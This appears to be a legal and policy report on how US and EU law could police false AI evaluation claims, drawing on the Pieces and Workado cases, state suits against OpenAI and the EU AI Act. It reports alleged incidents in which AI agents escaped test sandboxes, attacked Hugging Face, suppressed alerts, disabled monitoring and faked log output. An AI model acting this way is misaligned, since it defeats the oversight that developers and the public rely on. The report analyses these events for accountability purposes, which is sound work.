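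The proposal addresses a gap in SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could plausibly argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face met none of these definitions. However, the proposed changes would do little about false evaluation results, because they concern how developers supervise models, not what developers report about them.

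Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues that the extra cost of regulation could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI made much the same point in a 2025 letter to Newsom, where it wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. The objection is strongest if the new duties apply to every frontier developer. Most start-ups would be exempt if California limited the duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, as it does with the framework requirement. But Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they benefit OpenAI.

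## Consumer-protection law: Pieces, Workado and California v. OpenAI

Consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims about almost any product, usually without requiring proof that the seller meant to deceive. It therefore covers a coding score that a company invents to win customers, which SB 53 probably doesn't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Both have brought cases over accuracy figures for AI products. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its public statements about how safely it tests its models.

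### An error rate for hospital software

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. (A hallucination is a false or misleading output.) At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces had announced that the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

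A hospital can't learn much from the rate without knowing what it measures and which errors Pieces considered severe. If the rate is per summary, fewer than 54 of those 5.4 million summaries should contain a severe error. If it is per statement, and each summary contains 20 statements, the same rate allows up to 1,080 severe errors.

Such a low rate is hard to verify too. Suppose that reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were *p*, they would have a (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> chance of finding none. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

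$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If they found one, they would need about 474,000. At two minutes per summary, even the smaller number would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Software could do the checking, but then the reported rate would depend on how many errors the software missed.

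The Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state had found the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it may have violated the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. But the state doesn't appear to have published its own error rate or explained how it reached that conclusion. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that its rate was accurate. The case is therefore poor evidence of how wrong an accuracy figure has to be before a state will act.

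The settlement's terms are more useful. In its marketing, Pieces must disclose what its metrics mean, how it calculates them and any known risk of error, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG*. Kelley Drye adds that Pieces can have an auditor substantiate its figures instead of explaining them. The disclosure option resembles a small part of the STREAM checklist, but a state can enforce it.

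Pieces paid nothing under the agreement, which lasts five years, though Pieces says the state can cancel it on request after one year. The state could act where the hospitals might not have been able to. Under the Texas act, a business with assets of $25 million or more doesn't count as a consumer and can't sue, which probably rules out most major hospitals.

### A detector that was 98% accurate

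In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The FTC blamed the gap on the tool's training. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing.

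A score can therefore be accurate for one kind of text and still mislead the customers who see it. Suppose the detector did reach 98% on academic papers and 53% on everything else. A marketing firm whose texts were 10% academic could expect accuracy of 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 53, or 57.5%. Workado could have avoided much of the problem by stating which texts the 98% applied to.

The FTC finalised its order in August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detector works only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

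The lack of a fine is normal, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. But if Workado breaks the order, it can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC can also set aside an order, as it did in December 2025 with one against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool. Anyone who relies on the Workado order should therefore check that it is still in force.

### Evidence must come before the claim

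The evidence requirement in Workado's order is a version of a rule that applies to every advertiser. Since its *Pfizer* decision in 1972, the FTC has held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. Suppose a developer advertises that its model finds 90% of the security flaws in a program but has never tested this. Even if an outside evaluator measures 91% a month later, the developer broke the rule, because it had no evidence when it ran the advertisement.

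How much evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. If the advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as independent tests, the developer must have that proof. Otherwise the FTC considers the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. An advertised error rate for hospital software would need much better evidence than one for an app that recommends restaurants.

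The rule also covers what an advertisement implies. A developer that advertises 80% on SWE-bench Verified can use its logs to support the literal claim, but buyers may take the score to mean that the model fixes 80% of real software bugs. The score would be weak evidence for that implied claim, because OpenAI's audit found serious faults in many of the benchmark's tests.

A disclosure doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline, since the FTC recognises that people may read only the headline. This might have been a problem for Meta, which promoted the release with Maverick's score of 1417 while disclosing that the score came from an experimental version. Meta would reply that the label was right beside the score. The FTC would have to show that reasonable readers were still likely to be misled, and that the difference between the versions mattered to them.

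Companies don't need evidence for *puffery*, meaning vague or exaggerated praise that reasonable buyers don't take as fact. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute between grass-seed sellers, a federal appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but "50% Less Mowing" as a factual claim. Similarly, "our most helpful model yet" is probably puffery, but a stated hallucination rate is plainly a factual claim.

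Safety claims often fall somewhere between statements too vague to be false and statements a court can check. "We take safety seriously" is almost certainly too vague to be false. "We use appropriate safeguards" is also vague, but it implies that the company has some safeguards and has considered whether they are good enough. "Someone monitors every test" is specific enough for a court to check against staff rotas and logs. California's suit against OpenAI could depend on which of these OpenAI's statements resemble.

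### What California accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, over the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped from their test environment. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that:

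- it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight;
- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.

These are the state's summaries. To prove deception, the state will need OpenAI's actual words and their dates, because a promise about sandboxes could have been accurate when OpenAI made it but outdated by July.

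The claim about constant oversight seems the easiest to disprove, if OpenAI made it. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* adds that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The claim about appropriate safeguards is much vaguer, so OpenAI could defend it as opinion.

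According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls. That helps the state show that the sandbox failed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI knew beforehand that it would.

California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The gap is misleading only if OpenAI implied that its public disclosures were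 complete. If OpenAI described them as examples, the state would have to argue that the examples gave a false impression of the rest.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Like SB 53's ban, the suit could discourage disclosure. But the deception claim mainly challenges earlier assurances, so developers could also reduce their legal risk by promising less about their testing.

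### Deception and public nuisance

The complaint combines claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law. The UCL prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements fall under it. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

| | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
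|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | For deception, that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public | That OpenAI's conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with a right the public shares |
| Is a misleading statement necessary? | Yes, for deception | No |
| Main remedies | Injunction, civil penalties, restitution, disgorgement | Order to end the nuisance |

The deception claim depends on what OpenAI said about its testing, including its sandboxes, while the nuisance claim depends largely on an agent having escaped. The state could therefore have grounds for one claim without the other.

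"Fraudulent" has a much broader meaning in the UCL than in the wire fraud statute. The state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive reasonable members of their audience. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that any particular customer believed the statements or lost money. A judge, rather than a jury, will probably decide whether the statements were likely to deceive, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in government suits for UCL penalties.

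The state nevertheless accuses OpenAI of *knowingly* testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, both in the complaint and in the California Attorney General's Office's press release on the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Knowledge could increase the penalties, since judges consider how wilful a violation was. It could also help with the nuisance claim. In 2017, a California appeals court held manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI can argue that experiments on its own computers are very different from selling a poisonous product.

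The UCL's "unfair" branch covers practices that may be harmful even if nobody lied about them. Courts have used several tests for it, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. California could use this branch to challenge the experiments themselves. OpenAI could reasonably reply that developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere to find them before release.

SB 53 isn't among the statutes named on the complaint's first page. The state may still rely on it, because the UCL's "unlawful" branch lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other laws, so it's worth checking the full list of alleged violations before citing the case as a test of SB 53. A claim under the UCL alone has an advantage for the state because it avoids SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

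### How $2,500 could become billions

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. A law that took effect in 2024 lets the attorney general seek that last remedy, called disgorgement, in UCL cases.

The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers who saw it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. (The million is invented.)

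A case against Johnson & Johnson suggests that the higher kind of count is a danger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against the company for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted individual brochures, instruction leaflets and other communications as violations. OpenAI could argue that a post on its website is one statement no matter how many people read it. A judge may also set a penalty below the maximum after considering the seriousness of the conduct and the company's assets.

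Restitution would be harder to calculate. OpenAI would have to return money it obtained through deception, but most people probably subscribed to ChatGPT because it was useful. The state would therefore need evidence that the assurances about testing brought in customers or let OpenAI charge more.

### OpenAI's reply and the status of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that since the attack the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and notified affected organisations. If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI can more easily argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. That argument is a weaker answer to the deception claim, because a company can be no worse than its rivals and still describe its testing inaccurately.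 The later reports don't change whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true, but they may persuade a judge to impose a smaller penalty or a narrower injunction.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. California served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to Detrow and Myrow in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

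In the same report, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, suggests that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That could matter more than the penalties, because outsiders can't check OpenAI's assurances against its monitoring logs unless someone forces the company to disclose the logs. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

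The case was still at the allegations stage in late November 2026. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covers the attorney general's comments that month but reports no ruling. The published complaint has no case number, so readers can look for later developments by searching the San Francisco Superior Court's records for *People v. OpenAI Foundation*.

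Private groups can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. The loss requirement may be an obstacle for Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike California, the nonprofits treat the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk as true and argue that companies that believe such warnings should have to stop.

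### Florida and the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Most of the suit concerns harm to ChatGPT users, but part of it concerns safety testing. Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week before release and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state also alleges that OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

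A short evaluation could support Florida's negligence claim even if OpenAI said nothing about its testing, but to prove deception the state has to connect the evaluation to something OpenAI told the public. If OpenAI had called the testing thorough, a one-week schedule and complaints from staff would be evidence that this was misleading. OpenAI could reply that a week is enough if the tests are well designed and the company has enough people and computers to run them.

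The timing also limits Florida's use of the system card. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the model's system card in August, so the first customers could have relied on OpenAI's launch announcement but not on the card.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and its CEO includes claims for deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Fraudulent misrepresentation is harder to prove because it normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false and that someone relied on it. The deceptive practices law doesn't require proof of intent. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

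### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers and reportedly issued subpoenas in October 2026. A subpoena isn't an accusation of wrongdoing. Detrow and Myrow link the investigation to the Hugging Face attack and warn that such inquiries can take years.

The FTC's evidence rule could make its subpoenas especially useful for checking evaluation results. The agency can ask a developer which tests supported a safety claim on the day the claim was published. A developer that advertised a 99% success rate for a safety filter would have to produce the test, its date and the number of attempts. If it had run five tests and advertised only the best result, the other four could show that it lacked a reasonable basis for the claim. In court, the FTC would still have to prove that the evidence was inadequate.

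California prosecutors have a similar power to demand evidence for advertising claims. Private plaintiffs in California lack this power and must prove that a claim is false or misleading, not merely that the company never tested it. A customer who suspects that an AI company made up a score may therefore do better to complain to the attorney general than to sue.

### Is a system card a statement to consumers?

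Consumer-protection law applies most clearly to advertisements, and a system card doesn't look like one. It can be a long technical document, and developers write it largely for researchers, policymakers and safety specialists. Few ChatGPT subscribers have ever opened one. A developer could argue that a card can't mislead consumers who don't read it, and that it is closer to a scientific report than to marketing. The First Amendment protects scientific and political speech much more strongly than commercial speech. Because SB 53 requires large developers to publish some of the information in their cards, they can also say that they publish it to comply with the law rather than to sell a product.

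The best answer to these arguments comes from a case about shoes. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using suppliers that mistreated their workers, and Nike defended itself in press releases and letters. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that these could be commercial speech even though they were not ordinary advertisements. It considered three things:

- the speaker, who must normally be in business;
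- the audience, which can include buyers and also reporters or reviewers who are likely to repeat the message to them;
- the content, which must include factual claims about the company's products or operations that it makes to promote sales.

A system card easily satisfies the first condition. It often satisfies the second too, because developers usually publish cards when they launch a model, and journalists report the scores. The third is less certain. A table of coding scores helps sell a model, but a card may also contain material that does little to sell it, such as a frank account of how the model deceived its testers. Nike's statements qualified even though they concerned workingconditions rather than the quality of its shoes, so a company's description of its test environment could also qualify if it serves to reassure customers. *Kasky* was a 4–3 decision, and Nike settled before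 any court decided whether its statements were false.

The argument that cards are too technical for consumers isn't very strong either. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so the relevant reader of a card might be a bank's head of security. Johnson & Johnson's liability rested partly on instruction leaflets for doctors, who are also specialists. A legal duty to publish information also doesn't permit the publisher to mislead. Food companies must print nutrition labels, but a false label can still deceive shoppers.

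Materiality may be a bigger obstacle. A false biological-weapons score could matter a great deal to a regulator but very little to someone who uses a chatbot to write emails. The hypothetical company that reported 55% instead of 61% would probably argue that none of its customers chose its model because of that test. California could answer that many customers care whether a company's products endanger other people, as some of Nike's customers cared about its factories. It would need surveys or sales records to support this.

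Whether a score in the card is a commercial claim depends largely on how the company uses the card. It very likely is one if the company's sales staff send the card to a bank that has asked about safety, or if its product page repeats the score. A result that appears only in an appendix is a much harder case, even if it is the one a regulator would most want to be accurate.

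## The EU AI Act's duty to give the Commission correct information

A false biological-weapons score could mislead the officials who oversee the model, even if it matters little to customers. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, those officials work for the European Commission, which can demand a developer's evaluation results, test the model itself, and fine a developer that gives it wrong information, even through carelessness. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have fined anyone under them by early December.

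### The Commission's powers

Under the Act, a model's *provider* is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the models, including the test results. Some open-source models are exempt.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke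 dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, backed by fines, that the Commission exercises through its AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Use against a doubtful score |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | Ask for the logs behind the score |
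| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | Run the test again |
| 93 | Request corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Keep the model off the EU market until the provider fixes the problem |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Penalise a false answer or a refusal of access |

### What counts as wrong information

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". An executive who passed on a false score without taking reasonable care to check it could therefore expose the company to a fine. Under *Article 91*, the provider is also fully responsible for wrong answers its lawyers give on its behalf.

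If the Commission asks the invented company for its biological-weapons results and the company reports 55% across all ten runs instead of the true 61%, the reply is incorrect. The company could argue that its managers didn't know an employee had deleted four runs, but a careful company would probably have kept logs that revealed the deletion.

If the company sent only the six remaining runs and claimed nothing about others, the reply could still be incomplete, though the same silence might not violate the US law on false statements to the government. Much would depend on what the Commission asked for. A request for every run, including those the company discarded, leaves less room for argument than a request for "the results".

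Article 101 has no separate materiality test, though the gravity of the violation affects the fine. A 2017 case under EU merger law suggests how this could work. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying, during the 2014 review of its purchase of WhatsApp, that it couldn't reliably match the two services' users automatically. The Commission found that this had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it, and considered the breach at least negligent. It imposed the fine even though the false information had not changed its decision to approve the purchase.

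The rule on wrong information most naturally covers replies to the Commission's requests, so a false score in an advertisement would fall outside it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a report that a provider sends without a formal request, but the Commission can remove the doubt by requesting the same information. Unlike SB 53's ban, the rule isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so a provider could be fined for including an invented coding score in documents the Commission had requested.

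### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine depends on *T*, the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\ \text{€15 million})$$

A hypothetical provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the EU maximum for this provider is at least 600 times as large if a euro is worth at least a dollar. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

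A careless mistake that the provider quickly corrected should bring a fine far below the maximum, because the Commission must consider the violation's nature, gravity and duration and keep the fine proportionate. But the Commission does impose large fines on technology companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

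*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The Commission has five years to impose the fine. Each step it takes, such as requesting information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information. A provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

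### What a model report contains

Article 55 doesn't list the details a provider must record about each test. For those, providers can consult the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they put the model on the market.

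| Subject | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Method | The tests and tasks, and how the provider ran and scored them |
| Results | All results relevant to the model's systemic risks, comparisons with people where applicable, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Elicitation | How the testers got the model to perform, with enough effort to match what people misusing it could achieve |
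| Outside evaluators | What access and resources they had, and any available reports from them, or a justification if none took part |
| Updates | A revised report if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds |

The list overlaps with STREAM, but the information goes to a regulator that can ask for more. The request for *all* relevant results should also make selective reporting harder. For example, a signatory whose safety filter failed four tests before passing a fifth could not report only the fifth.

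The five random samples let officials see what the model did, but they can easily miss cheating. If a model cheated on one task in ten, five random samples would include a case of it only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

The Code also expects independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the Act itself obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts. Article 55 does not state this explicitly, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own tests are enough.

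### Who signed the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one that matters for dangerous-capability tests, and Meta had refused to sign any of the Code. Companies may have joined or left since then.

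The Code is voluntary, and signing it doesn't exempt a company from the Act. It gives signatories a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, whereas Meta, which didn't sign, has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office promised to work closely with signatories during the first year.

Signing the Code can also affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account. It doesn't specify how. A provider that kept its commitments could reasonably ask for a smaller fine, but if a provider promised to report all its results and left some out, the Commission might use the promise as evidence of negligence. Breaking the Code is not itself grounds for a fine, so the Commission would still have to show that the provider violated the Act.

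### Checking a score

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the provider's information is insufficient. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

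This access would help the Commission catch the kind of hidden human work alleged at Nate. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the test questions. Otherwise, the provider could train its next model on them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider their ties to the industry, including any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI might count against appointing METR. The rules don't automatically exclude evaluators with such ties, which is sensible because the people who know how to test frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them.

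Even with full access, the Commission may not detect a deleted result by rerunning a test. In the invented case, the four deleted runs averaged 70% and the other six 55%. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that gap suggests a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. The mean of ten runs then has a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 4.5. Two ten-run tests with no runs deleted would differ by more than 6 points about 18% of the time, so a rerun score of 61% would not by itself prove the reported 55% false. The original logs would be much better evidence. A rerun is more useful for catching an invented score or a provider that tested a different model.

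According to etailment, the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on providers' statements. The Commission does not appear to have carried out a formal evaluation under Article 92 yet. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter in which three civil-society groups and their supporters complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results.

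### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Arab48 says these companies answered questions about safety, so it isn't clear how many companies the Commission asked about evaluations.

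The requests seem to be binding, although their title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that an answer was optional. They concerned models, and under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information. Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer simple requests about certain AI *systems*, the products built on models.

By early November all the companies had replied and the Commission was analysing their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

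Commission officials said in July that both companies told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If a provider leaves an incident out of its reply because its monitoring missed it, the Commission would have to judge whether that was negligent by deciding whether reasonable care required better monitoring.

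Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the Commission is investigating both companies. That probably refers to the requests for information, since in November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step. By early December, the Commission does not seem to have announced proceedings that could lead to a fine.

### Tests before release

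The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Commission therefore has no power over the escapes during testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

The exemption should be less of a problem for the evaluation results of a model that a company sells, because the model's documentation has to cover the testing process and the Act's preamble expects the provider to evaluate the model, particularly before release. It is more of a problem when a model performs so alarmingly in tests that the company never releases it. The company might then have no duty to the Commission, even if the result would help officials understand what the company's next model could do.

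Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This later deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, available since April 2025, but not to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What the public sees

Because the model report goes to a regulator, a provider can include details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Officials can read the questions in a biological-weapons test and see where the safeguards failed. The procedural rules generally protect business secrets and other confidential information that the Commission obtains in proceedings.

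The public gets much less information. The Code asks signatories to publish a summary of the model report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive information. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, of any fine it imposes, but does not require it to inform the public.

Suppose the invented company publishes a score of 55% and later admits to the Commission that the true figure was 61%. Nothing in Articles 91 or 101 makes the company correct its website. Similarly, the FDA had the results of GSK's antidepressant trials, but most doctors didn't. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a dated notice whenever a provider corrects a score it has also published. The notice could warn customers not to rely on the old figure without revealing the test questions.

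## Mandatory independent audits: Illinois SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act

The European Commission can demand a developer's logs and rerun its tests, but in the United States outsiders mostly test frontier models by invitation. The developer chooses the evaluator, decides what they can see and for how long, and often has a say in what they publish. A mandatory audit takes some of those choices away from the developer. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further.

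### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. The original plan was two days.
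- OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a broader pattern.
- They could not run the internal model that was mainly responsible, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
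- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and terms of the work.
- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI was fairly generous within these terms. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. METR estimates that it ended up with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on that board. But OpenAI could have refused, and the investigators would then have had to publish a weaker report or none.

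METR also admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in the future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, which made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another. All the fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but an auditor who relies on logs still has to ask whether the model could write to them. The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In a summary of the same title, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol.

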